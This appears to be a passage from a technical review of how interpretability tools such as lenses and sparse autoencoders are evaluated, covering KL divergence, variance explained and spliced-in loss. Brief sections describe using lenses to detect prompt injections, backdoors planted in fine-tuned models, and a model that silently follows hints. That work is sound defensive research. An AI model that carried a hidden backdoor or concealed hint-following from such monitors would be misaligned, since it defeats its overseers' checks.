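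Two further tests don't have that weakness because they measure effects on the model. In the ablation test, Gurnee and colleagues took each lens's vector for the intermediate concept, removed the activation's component along it, and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's output changed. Here KL divergence measures the size of an effect and is not a fidelity loss. On the multihop prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction.

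The swap test replaces one concept with another. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors for the original concept and its replacement, and let V⁺ be its pseudoinverse. The coordinates of the activation along the two vectors are c = V⁺h, and the edited activation is

h′ = h + V( σ(c) − c )

where σ exchanges the two coordinates. The rest of the activation stays as it was. On a prompt asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step factual prompts, Jacobian lens swaps put the new concept's answer first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two lenses' vectors did substantially worse on all three models.

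Swapping the intermediate ("spider") took effect about 17% earlier (the median) than swapping the answer ("8"), which suggests that the model uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer. If the vector for "spider" already contained some "8", the two swaps should work at the same depth.

Ranking the lenses by agreement with the model's output reverses the order. The tuned lens had the lowest KL divergence at every depth. The Jacobian lens had the highest through most of the network, above even the logit lens, although the directions it picks out did the most to change the answer.

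Gurnee and colleagues blame the tuned lens's objective, which they call correlational rather than causal, but a result in their appendix shows that fitting correlations can't be the whole explanation. They built a "template lens", which averages the activations just before a given word is due and uses that average as a linear detector for the word. This method is also correlational, and like the tuned lens it sometimes reads out the answer in early layers. Yet on the two-step prompts it recovered slightly more intermediates than the Jacobian lens, though it was slightly less successful at swaps. Training on KL over ordinary text, where usually only the next token matters, may be a larger part of the problem.

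### The constant term in early layers

In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's low KL comes from averaging. None of the three lenses gives meaningful readouts there, yet the tuned lens still has the lowest KL. Gurnee and colleagues compared the tuned lens's vectors with the logit lens's and found a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the tuned lens's matrix A is close to the identity. When they removed the constant b, which is the same for every input, the KL divergence between the two lenses' readouts fell almost to zero, so nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage at these depths comes from b.

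They conclude that the tuned lens ignores the input here. Strictly, its readout still depends on h, exactly as the logit lens's does. Only its improvement over the logit lens does not depend on the input, so a reader learns nothing about the prompt from that improvement.

An input-blind correction can lower KL a great deal. For any lens whose readout is qᵢ when the model's output is pᵢ,

E[ KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ) ] ≥ KL( p̄ ‖ q̄ )

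where p̄ and q̄ are the averages over all positions. The right-hand side is large if the lens gives some tokens too much probability overall and others too little. Belrose and colleagues measured exactly this quantity for the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B and found 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The logit lens's average KL there can't be lower than that, however much its readouts depend on the input. A fitted constant can remove much of the excess without any new information from the activation.

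Most of the gap between these two lenses in early layers is miscalibration, in the sense used earlier for refitting. Belrose and colleagues describe a natural baseline, a version of the logit lens with a learned constant and no matrix. Only the full tuned lens's improvement over this baseline is evidence that its matrix A is useful.

### Where a low KL is what the user wants

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to follow the model's prediction as it forms, and KL divergence is a sensible loss for that purpose. They also tested whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. For one layer of Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, each orthogonal to the ones before, and then removed the same directions from the model's activations. Directions that mattered more to the lens tended to matter more to the model, with a rank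 correlation of 0.89, and they found no direction that was important to the lens but unimportant to the model.

A second experiment, on Pythia 160M, tested whether changing an activation affected the lens's output and the model's output in similar ways. It replaced the part of the activation lying along the lens's ten most important directions with the corresponding part from another input, then compared the changes in the two outputs. The changes agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

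This is compatible with the later ablation and swap results. The 2023 experiments removed or replaced the directions that matter most to the lens's output as a whole, while the 2026 experiments used the vector that a lens assigns to one particular word. A lens could depend on all the right directions and still attach the word "red" to the directions that represent Mars. The models also differ greatly in size, and Pythia 410M may do little multi-step reasoning in a single pass, which would leave little of it for a lens to fail to show.

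The tuned lens has practical uses that depend on predicting the output well. Belrose and colleagues used it to try to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input. They recorded the probability the lens gave each possible answer at every layer of Pythia 12B. A standard outlier detector using these records separated injected prompts from normal ones almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. The same method with the logit lens did worse on most tasks. But a simpler detector that used a middle layer's activations, without any lens, did just as well on those five, so the result supports the tuned lens over the logit lens more than it supports lenses in general.

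Questions on which the lens's top answer kept changing until a late layer tended to be ones that the model had learned late in training. This link was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks. The tuned lens, which had the lower KL, was therefore also more informative for a user who wanted to know when the model's answer settled.

The model's final output isn't always the best target, even when the goal is prediction. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave models sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process with unobserved states for which the correct next-token probabilities can be calculated. The tuned lens's readouts at intermediate layers were closer to the correct probabilities than the model's output was. KL divergence from the model's output would penalize those readouts for differing from it, even though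 they were more accurate.

### Evidence from outside the original team

Gurnee and colleagues invented the Jacobian lens and also built the comparison that it won. They wrote the prompts, chose the positions at which to read them and limited the intermediates to single tokens. That limit makes all three lenses look better, though it doesn't obviously favour any one of them. When they tried intermediates of up to four tokens, the Jacobian lens's performance fell sharply. They have published their prompts and an implementation, which makes the result easier to check than most.

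Others have found the Jacobian lens straightforward to build. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports that separately written code produced a lens with a cosine similarity of 0.9984 to a published one, which confirms the construction but doesn't show that the lens is useful. *J-Space* (2026) tried a version of the spider prompt on the small open model Gemma 3 4B. "Spiders" topped the Jacobian lens's list at layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

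*JLence*, a reimplementation on four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, used a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. On the largest model, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25, and the logit lens did so at layer 31. The Jacobian lens also kept "France", the intermediate step, near the top of its list from layer 25 to layer 40. This is better evidence of informativeness than the early "Paris", because Paris is the answer and the tuned lens also shows the answer early.

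*JLence* also suggests that the Jacobian lens isn't always worst at matching the output. At layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the Jacobian lens's top token matched the model's in about 11% of cases, against 3% for the logit lens. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the logit lens did as well or better in the middle layers. Matching the top token is a cruder test than KL, so these results don't directly contradict the original ones, but the reversal may depend on the model.

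The swaps were less precise on these models. On the largest one, replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about France as intended, but it also changed its answer for the capital of Germany from Berlin to Beijing. The vector labelled "France" in that model seems to represent something broader, such as European countries. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the same swap did not change the answer about Germany.

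*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens fitted on only 25 prompts. The reviewer considers the lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less so for confirming them, and wants more data on false positives. One reader replied with a test of whether the lens could detect a model that silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746, and a method that only counted words in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance, so the test didn't show that the lens provided more information than the text on that task.

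The review also discusses why the Jacobian lens works. Among the original paper's own variants, lenses that considered only the effect on the current position's output beat the logit lens only mildly. Most of the measured gain came from including later positions. A model that reads the name "Michael Jordan" retrieves "basketball" well before it would output the word, and a lens based only on the next token need not show it. So one problem with KL as a score for lenses may be that researchers compute it against a single next token.

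Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used lenses to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. They took the difference between a tampered model's weights and the original's, decoded it into words, and checked how high a word naming the backdoor ranked. The Jacobian lens gave a better median rank across layers than the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely gave a better rank once they combined the layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, and pass@k doesn't count these false alarms.

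A refined version, the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, did better than the logit lens in all 12 settings. It averages the Jacobians separately over eight clusters of similar activations, then weights the clusters so that the lens recovers known intermediate concepts on a set of practice questions. Its fitting objective is therefore close to what people want from a lens. But it needs labelled examples, and its score on questions like those would be weaker evidence of how well it works elsewhere.

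The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the logit and tuned lenses as tools mainly for estimating the next token, and the Jacobian lens as a tool for describing how an activation influences outputs. Most of the outside evidence compares the Jacobian lens with the logit lens, so the claim that the tuned lens recovers the fewest intermediates still rests mainly on the original paper.

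### The failed replication on GPT-2

The attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 is the most negative result so far. The lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested on GPT-2 small. On GPT-2 medium it did better at 1 layer of 23, and only barely, with median ranks of 220 and 221. The implementation looks sound, since setting J to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly and the computed derivatives agreed with direct measurements to about one part in a million.

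Those ranks are where each lens placed the model's top next token, over 60 held-out prompts. Like KL divergence, this test measures agreement with the model's output, and the original paper also found the Jacobian lens worst on such tests. Gurnee and colleagues would therefore predict this result. The test can't show whether the lens finds intermediate concepts, because no prompt had a known intermediate concept.

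The replicator also took a measurement that is harder to dismiss, checking how much probability each lens gave to the tokens one to five places ahead. The Jacobian lens should be good at this, but it did worse at every distance, by 8 to 9 nats on the small model and 5 to 7 on the medium one. Miscalibration could explain some of the gap, since a badly scaled lens can lose many nats on a token it ranks fairly high. But the gap is very large, and on the medium model it was wider for the later tokens than for the first.

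Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 barely changed the results. Leaving out the first tokens of each sequence, where activations are unusual, improved the typical early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, still much worse than the logit lens. The logit lens was discovered on GPT-2 and works unusually well there, so the Jacobian lens had less to correct. The results on GPT-2 and the smallest Qwen model make it doubtful that the Jacobian lens is worth using on small models.

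The replication also produced a false win for the Jacobian lens. When the replicator kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J and set the rest to zero, the lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but its top five tokens were always filler such as commas and spaces. Only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts. The remaining entries in J came from two dimensions in which GPT-2's activations are known to be extremely large, regardless of the text.

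Commas and spaces are common, so a lens that always lists them will often place the correct next token fairly high. The score improved because the lens had come to give nearly the same output for every input, just as the tuned lens's KL in early layers improves through its constant. The score did not reveal this problem, but counting how many different tokens the lens ever ranked first did, and that count takes one line of code.

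## Squared error counts variance, not use

Giving every tool its best decoder removes miscalibration from the comparison, but squared error still weights each direction by its variance, and that weighting alone can misrank tools.

### Two parts with amplitudes 3 and 1

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, 3a and b, where a and b are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal odds. The first coordinate has variance 9 and the second has variance 1. One tool reveals only a, so its best output is (3a, 0). Another reveals only b, so its best output is (0, b).

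| Tool | MSE | FVE | Bits about the activation | Accuracy on an answer that depends only on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals a | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% |
| Reveals b | 9 | 0.1 | 1 | 100% |

Both tools give one bit about the activation, but if the model's answer depends only on b, someone using the first tool can only guess the answer. The model can use b despite its small amplitude, because a later layer can multiply it by a large weight. Training on squared error also pushes tools toward reporting a, because a tool that can pass on only one bit gets the lowest error that way.

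In general, FVE is a weighted average. For any set of perpendicular directions that spans the space,

FVE = Σ λᵢ rᵢ / Σ λᵢ

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i and rᵢ is the share of it that the tool explains. The weights λᵢ come from the activations alone, so nothing about the later layers enters the score. If a later layer reads the activation through a vector g, the error that reaches it is g·(x − x̂), which can be zero or large for the same MSE.

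*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same MSE and sparsity while each is better for a different readout. This happens in the example if both amplitudes are 1, since each tool then has an FVE of 0.5 and is useless for the other coordinate. So rescaling every direction to equal variance isn't a full remedy. It would turn the scores of 0.9 and 0.1 into a tie, which is right only if the model uses both parts equally.

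The weights can be far more lopsided than 9 to 1. In the models Delisle and Tan studied, a single direction could hold up to 99.9% of the variance, and their SAEs reconstructed it almost exactly. If that direction holds a share w of the variance, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is roughly the reported figure divided by 1 − w. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this turns the reported 0.04% into the 33% mentioned earlier, a factor of about 800. Removing the dominant direction from SAE training reduced the error in the rest by 33.9% for Qwen, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% for the other models. The lopsided weights therefore hide a large error without causing most of it.

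### Equal use, unequal variance

A network can also give very different amounts of variance to two features it uses in the same way. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, discuss a small network that had to report two features of a string of binary inputs (the original experiments are in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, 2024). The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, and a linear classifier could read both from the last hidden layer. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%. A reconstruction could therefore lose everything a linear classifier can read about the hard feature and still have an FVE of about 0.95.

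The gap arises partly because the network learns the easy feature first. When the researchers trained it on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. The network can also represent a nonlinear feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more dimensions. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks, and a similar bias toward features that are common in the training data over rare ones. These were controlled tasks, so we can't infer from them how large the gap is for a language model's features.

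The same bias can make comparisons between networks misleading. A network trained on both features computed both, but its internals looked very similar to those of a network trained only on the easy feature and very different from those of one trained only on the hard feature.

### Seven per cent of a concept vector

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the J-space of a layer as the set of activations that are sums of a few Jacobian-lens vectors with non-negative weights. To get a vector for a concept, the researchers recorded a large language model's activation just before it responded to a request to talk about that concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated each concept vector with 16 lens vectors. This J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance.

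To see which part controls the model's output, they prompted it to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They then replaced the vector for the chosen item with the vector for an item outside the model's ten most likely answers. They made every change the same size and counted how often the new item reached the top five.

| What they swapped | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
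| Pure Jacobian-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to depend on the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values at every layer and position, the remainder's effect fell to zero. In a second test, they told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. It reported the concept nearly as often when they added the J-space part as when they added the pure lens vector, but rarely when they added the remainder, even at several times the strength.

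A tool that rebuilt only the remainder would explain about 93% of the variance of a typical concept vector, and one that rebuilt only the J-space part would explain about 7%. FVE would then rank the first tool higher, even though the second would reveal more about what the model is ready to output. This is an inference, because the experiment didn't score any real tools.

The swaps gave both parts equal length, but in an unmodified concept vector the remainder is almost four times as long as the J-space part. The swaps therefore compare the effect per unit of length, not the contribution each part makes in an ordinary run. Testing the model's output also favours lens vectors, which are built to point in directions that affect its words. The remainder may have many other functions. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model could still produce fluent text and parse its input with the J-space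 suppressed, so someone studying grammar might learn more from the tool with the higher FVE.

### Errors of the same length

A more direct test is to put different errors of the same length into a model and compare their effects, as Gurnee did in 2024 with SAEs for GPT-2. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities much more than replacing it with a random point the same distance away. SAE errors therefore seemed unusually harmful.

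Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the gap but argued that the random points were a poor comparison. Random noise spreads evenly over all dimensions, while real activations vary much more along some dimensions than others. If the model responds to only r of its d dimensions, a fraction r/d of the noise's squared length has an effect.

They therefore built noise with a more realistic shape from the difference between two other activations, either real ones or random ones with the same covariance. An earlier attempt at a realistic comparison had moved the activation towards another one, which partly erases the original and does extra damage. Over about two million tokens, the new noise generally had an effect closer to that of the SAE errors. The two effects were nearly the same at layer 6, but the match varied considerably between layers.

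SAE errors therefore no longer look abnormally harmful. But the experiment is still evidence against using squared error to measure effect, since the even noise and the realistic noise had the same length but changed the output by different amounts. Lee and Heimersheim also rescaled the errors of several SAEs to the same length. Among SAEs trained in the usual way, the errors of the sparser ones changed the output more, so MSE may understate how much more damage a very sparse SAE does than a less sparse one.

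### Pixels and objects

In images, the directions with the most pixel variance can be less useful for recognizing objects than those with the least. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) trained classifiers on small photographs, keeping only some of these directions each time. A classifier trained on the highest-variance directions, which held 90% of the variance, reached 45% accuracy. Another, trained on an overlapping set of the lowest-variance directions, which held 20%, reached 55%.

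An autoencoder trained on squared error learns the high-variance directions first, so its reconstructions look good long before its internal features are useful for recognition. At the same reconstruction error, accuracy on a ten-class task ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

Balestriero and LeCun also showed that, with a linear encoder of K dimensions, the two goals agree fully only if the K leading patterns of variation in the images are also the K leading patterns in the labels. This never held exactly in their data, but it came close for images without backgrounds, even when the encoder had a fifth as many dimensions as the image. Backgrounds, finer categories and higher resolution made the goals diverge.

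Ghandikota, in *The 'Ill-Posed' Reconstruction Gap of Masked Autoencoders*, trained 586 networks to fill in hidden parts of images. Among networks with nearly equal MSE, accuracy varied by 55 to 65 percentage points. Most of that spread comes from deliberately training some networks towards the labels and others away from them, so the result shows that networks with nearly equal MSE can differ this much, but not that they usually do.

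The problem may be milder for activations than for pixels. Much of the variance in pixels comes from lighting and backgrounds, but a model computes its own activations, so it could in principle keep useless variance small. Results from Lampinen and colleagues and from Delisle and Tan suggest that models often don't.

### Local factor models and SAEs

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, compared SAEs with a tool that divides activation space into regions. This tool, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), describes an activation mainly by the centre of its region and an offset from it:

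x ≈ μₖ + Wₖ z

Here μₖ is the centre of region k, Wₖ contains ten directions in which activations in that region vary, and z gives the position along them. An SAE can combine different latents for every activation, while an MFA is limited to the ten directions of the region, so the SAE should usually have the lower error. These are the MSEs on ten million activations:

| Model and layer | SAE | MFA, 1,000 regions | MFA, 8,000 regions | MFA, 32,000 regions |
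|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 |

According to the paper's text, SAEs had the lower error in every setting, but its figures show otherwise at Llama's layer 8 and for the largest MFA at Gemma's layer 18.

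In a steering test, the researchers pushed activations towards a region's centre or along an SAE latent. A language model then rated how well the resulting text expressed the intended concept and how fluent it was. The MFAs' median score was roughly double the SAEs' on Gemma. On Llama, it was about a third higher except at layer 8, the only layer where every MFA had a lower MSE than the SAE. The MSE and the steering scores therefore disagreed almost everywhere.

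The two tools got their concept labels from different sources and changed the activations in different ways, which could explain some of the difference. Comparing MFAs with each other avoids this problem. Increasing the number of regions from 1,000 to 32,000 reduced the MSE by roughly 18% to 30%, depending on the layer, but didn't consistently improve steering.

MFAs also beat SAEs in all eight comparisons at finding the part of an activation that carries a particular piece of information. For example, they scored 85.7% against 71.7% at isolating a place's continent in Gemma. But Shafran and colleagues trained new, much smaller MFAs on data from these tasks, so the scores don't measure the tools in the table. On the tasks about places, a model with a single region did just as well, so dividing the space into regions can't explain the advantage there.

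The estimated fraction of each decomposition that was interpretable was 0.96 for MFAs and 0.29 for SAEs. This comparison is hard to trust because the criteria differed. For an SAE latent, a language model judged whether an existing label fitted the text, whereas for an MFA offset, people judged whether similar activations shared a concept. The steering results are better evidence that the tool with the lower MSE wasn't the more useful one.

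### A linear copy of a network

The same fault affects tools that imitate a model's outputs. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate model to the network's predictions. The surrogate explained 92% of the variance in those predictions but only 67% of the variance in the actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model fitted directly to the costs.

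So the surrogate closely matched the network but missed what made the network better than a linear model. Squared error gave the nonlinear part of the predictions little weight because that part had little variance. But the drop from 78% to 67% is oddly large. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits to the same data, it would mean that most of the network's own error was a linear function of its inputs. Some of the drop may therefore come from how Eshbaugh fitted or tested the models.

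On house prices, the surrogate explained about 65% of the variance in the network's predictions for middle incomes, which the network had trained on, and about the same share for the highest incomes. But it predicted actual prices worse than the network for middle incomes and better for the highest incomes, a reversal that the fidelity score didn't show.

Actual costs and prices aren't part of a network's computation, so these results matter most to people who use a surrogate to learn about the world. Someone who only wants to know what the network does can still rely on the 92% as a measure of how closely a linear rule matches it. In a third experiment, the fidelity score correctly indicated a poor match. The network had learned x·sin(x), which no straight line can fit, and the surrogate scored about zero.

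### Why a low FVE is still a warning

Most of the tests above looked for something the researchers already had in mind, such as an object class, a named concept or a continent. The variance a tool leaves unexplained may contain computation that nobody has thought to test for. Squared error has the advantage of not needing a list of things to look for.

A small enough error also protects every readout at once. For any vector g that a later layer might use,

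( g·(x − x̂) )² ≤ ‖g‖² ‖x − x̂‖²

so if the MSE is close to zero, no readout of moderate strength can change much. The required FVE can be very high, however. In the example with amplitudes 3 and 1, only an FVE above 0.95 guarantees that a tool explains more than half the variance of b. For the Qwen activations, guaranteeing 90% of the variance outside the dominant direction would take an FVE of about 0.9999.

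This guarantee covers the reconstruction but not the latents that people read. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on artificial data built from known directions. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no SAE recovered the full set of directions, and the SAEs used about ten times as many latents per example as the data required. Checking sparsity would have exposed that problem, but it can miss others. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three types of SAE with the correct target sparsity explained 67% to 73% of the variance and recovered almost none of the true directions. A fourth type recovered nearly all of them in one of two settings. A high FVE is therefore weaker evidence for a tool than a low FVE is against it.

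Unexplained variance does seem to matter in real models. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) split the errors of SAEs for Gemma 2 9B into a part that a linear map could predict from the activation and a part that it couldn't. Adding either part back to the reconstruction reduced the model's next-token loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. SAEs trained on the errors also found latents, and those from the linearly predictable part were somewhat more interpretable. Larger SAEs mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones, which suggests that they were missing something systematic.

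*ScopeSAE* (2026) introduces an SAE whose normalized MSE was 0.24 with 64 active latents, compared with 0.13 for a standard SAE. Its KL divergence was more than four times as high. The paper attributes both results to the method removing parts of the activation that are irrelevant to prediction, because the model predicted the next token better with the reconstruction in place. But a reconstruction that improves the model's predictions has changed the computation it is supposed to describe. The discarded parts might still matter for later tokens, or for rare behaviour that hardly affects the average loss, so the high MSE remains a reason for doubt until someone tests them.

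## Cross-entropy with spliced-in reconstructions

Splicing a reconstruction into the model runs the later layers on it, so errors count according to how much they change the model's predictions. Squared error does not take the later layers into account.

### Running the rest of the model on a reconstruction

To measure how much a tool's reconstructions raise the cross-entropy loss, a researcher runs the model twice on held-out text, once normally and once with the reconstruction replacing one layer's activation at every token position. Later attention layers move information between positions, so a bad reconstruction at one position can also raise the loss on later tokens.

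In the earlier example with coordinates 3a and b, the tool that reveals a had the lower squared error, although the model's answer depends only on b. Suppose the model normally answers correctly and with near certainty. Without b, its answers are no better than chance, so splicing in the reconstruction that reveals a raises the cross-entropy on the answer by at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Splicing in the reconstruction that reveals b does not raise it, so the increase in cross-entropy ranks the two tools correctly.

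For a small error e = x − x̂ at one position, the KL divergence between the model's normal output there and its spliced output is roughly

KL ≈ ½ eᵀ Jᵀ F J e

where J holds the derivatives of the token scores with respect to the activation, and F = diag(p) − ppᵀ depends on the output probabilities p. Squared error is just eᵀe, which treats all directions of error alike.

In some comparisons, splicing adds little to what MSE already shows. Gao and colleagues found that when they fixed the number of active latents and varied only the size of the SAE, MSE closely predicted how much splicing raised the cross-entropy. But at the same MSE, SAEs that keep the k largest strengths raised it less than other types did. When the researchers activated many more latents than an SAE had used in training, its MSE got much worse, while its cross-entropy after splicing worsened less. Splicing therefore adds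 the most when comparing different kinds of tools.

Cross-entropy results are harder to compare between layers. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, found that SAEs for later layers of Llama 3 8B had more accurate reconstructions, and that the rest of the model amplified their errors less. A small increase in cross-entropy from splicing at a late layer may therefore partly reflect how little computation remains. On GPT-2 Small, depth mattered much less.

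### Zeros or the mean as the baseline

Loss recovered depends on what the researcher substitutes for the activation to define 0%. Suppose the undisturbed model has a loss of 3.0, zeros raise it to 12.0, and the mean activation raises it to 7.0. Two SAEs then score as follows:

| SAE | Spliced-in cross-entropy | Splice cost | Recovered, against zeros | Recovered, against the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
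| A | 3.2 | 0.2 | 97.8% | 95% |
| B | 3.4 | 0.4 | 95.6% | 90% |

SAE B does twice as much damage as SAE A, but against zeros the two look almost equally good.

The choice of baseline can't change the order of two SAEs at the same layer of the same model, but it can change the order across layers. Suppose splicing in an SAE at another layer raises the loss by 0.15 nats, while replacing the activations there with zeros raises it by 5 nats and replacing them with their mean raises it by 4. This SAE recovers 97.0% of the loss against the zero baseline, which is less than SAE A recovers, but 96.3% against the mean baseline, which is more than SAE A recovers.

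Zeros are a poor baseline because they remove the average activation, which later layers rely on, so part of the damage does not come from losing information about the input. Gao and colleagues argue that zeros in the residual stream raise the loss so much that even very poor explanations score well. Their largest SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss against zeros, but with the reconstructions spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small increase in loss can correspond to a large reduction in training compute. Gao and colleagues prefer the compute figure to loss recovered, although few researchers have the range of trained models needed to calculate it.

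*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) uses the mean instead, which is also the baseline in FVE. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that scores from the two baselines aren't comparable. Zeros remain common. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* used them in July 2026, and *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) lists loss recovered among the main improvements of its new design. Papers could avoid the problem by reporting the increase in loss from splicing and the loss under both baselines, so that readers can calculate either percentage.

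### KL divergence from the original output

Cross-entropy compares the spliced model with the text, so a disturbance can lower the loss as well as raise it. Let t be the true distribution of the next token in some context, p the model's normal output and q its output with the reconstruction in place. The expected splice cost in that context is

Σ t(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) ) = KL(t ‖ q) − KL(t ‖ p)

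If the model predicted text perfectly, t would equal p and the splice would raise cross-entropy by KL(p ‖ q). For a real model, the splice can leave cross-entropy unchanged or even lower it when q is far from p. Suppose a reconstruction lowers the probability of the actual next token from 0.4 to 0.2 in one place and raises it from 0.2 to 0.4 in another. The two changes in cross-entropy cancel, but the KL divergence averages about 0.10 nats across the two places if we treat all other tokens as a single entry.

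KL divergence suits studying the model because it counts every departure from the model's normal output as an error. This is why the ScopeSAE reconstructions mentioned earlier did well on cross-entropy and badly on KL. KL is also less noisy, since it uses the whole distribution at each position and not just the token that came next.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal get some of the same protection by taking the absolute value of the loss difference for each sequence before averaging. They use the result to upper-bound the original model's average loss. The bound is the sum of the loss of a spliced model restricted to a fixed set of latents, the average difference, a penalty for new text that needs latents outside the set, and a margin for sampling error. They count a bound as meaningful if it is below the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. This standard is easy to meet, and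 the bounds for GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B all met it. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that the bound concerns only prediction, and that whether anyone can interpret the latents is a separate question.

### Equal scores, different latents

Like a high FVE, a low splice cost or KL divergence is evidence about the reconstruction as a whole and not about the latents.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this by training SAEs whose latents had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. On both cross-entropy and KL, these SAEs closely matched and sometimes beat fully trained SAEs of the older type that uses a sparsity penalty. The paper takes this as evidence that a good score on either metric doesn't show that an SAE's latents are meaningful.

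However, the constraint still leaves room for learning. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction worth learning, so a latent with a similarity of 0.8 to the random direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to the useful one. SAEs whose directions stayed random did somewhat worse on both scores. Learning therefore improves the scores, but not enough for them to show that a particular latent is right.

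Board games allow a more direct check, because a model trained on game transcripts has to keep track of a board that researchers can see. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) trained SAEs on models of chess and Othello. For each property of the board, such as a knight on a given square, it identified the latent that detects the property best. Its coverage score is the average F1 of these latents, a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall.

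In chess, Gated SAEs, the design from *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, recovered more loss than ordinary SAEs whose sparsity penalty changed during training, but their coverage was about the same. Doubling the number of latents from 4,096 to 8,192 improved coverage but did not visibly change loss recovered at a given sparsity. Someone choosing by loss recovered would therefore have had no reason to prefer the larger SAE, even though its latents described the board better.

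The researchers chose which properties to count and invented the changing penalty themselves, so these results aren't neutral. They also found that the measures broadly agreed. The SAEs with the best balance of sparsity and loss recovered also had the best coverage, and their latents made the most sense on manual inspection.

### A concept on one token in 10,000

Suppose an SAE loses a concept that matters on one token in 10,000, and the loss on that token rises by 5 nats. The model's probability for the correct token falls by a factor of about 150, but the average loss rises by only 5/10,000 = 0.0005 nats. In the example where replacing the activations with zeros gives a loss of 12.0, loss recovered falls by less than 0.006 percentage points.

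Sampling noise would hide a difference this small. The *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* protocol covers 128,000 tokens, so the concept would matter on about 13 of them. If the per-token difference in loss between two SAEs has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, and tokens are independent, the standard error of the average is 0.0014 nats, nearly three times the effect. Using KL doesn't help, because it averages over the same tokens.

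An SAE trained to minimize an average loss can miss rare concepts. In one of the artificial datasets in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the most common features were active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three in a million. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. These SAEs minimized squared error, but the spliced-in losses give rare tokens just as little weight.

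One remedy is to average only over text in which the concept matters. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* does this for sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a book to someone, which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". It splices in reconstructions and measures how much more probable the model finds "Mary" than "John". It also runs the reverse test, replacing the activation with

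x̄ + (x − x̂)

where x̄ is now the mean over these sentences. This keeps what the SAE missed and removes what it captured. If the model can still pick the right name, the SAE has left out information that is enough for the task.

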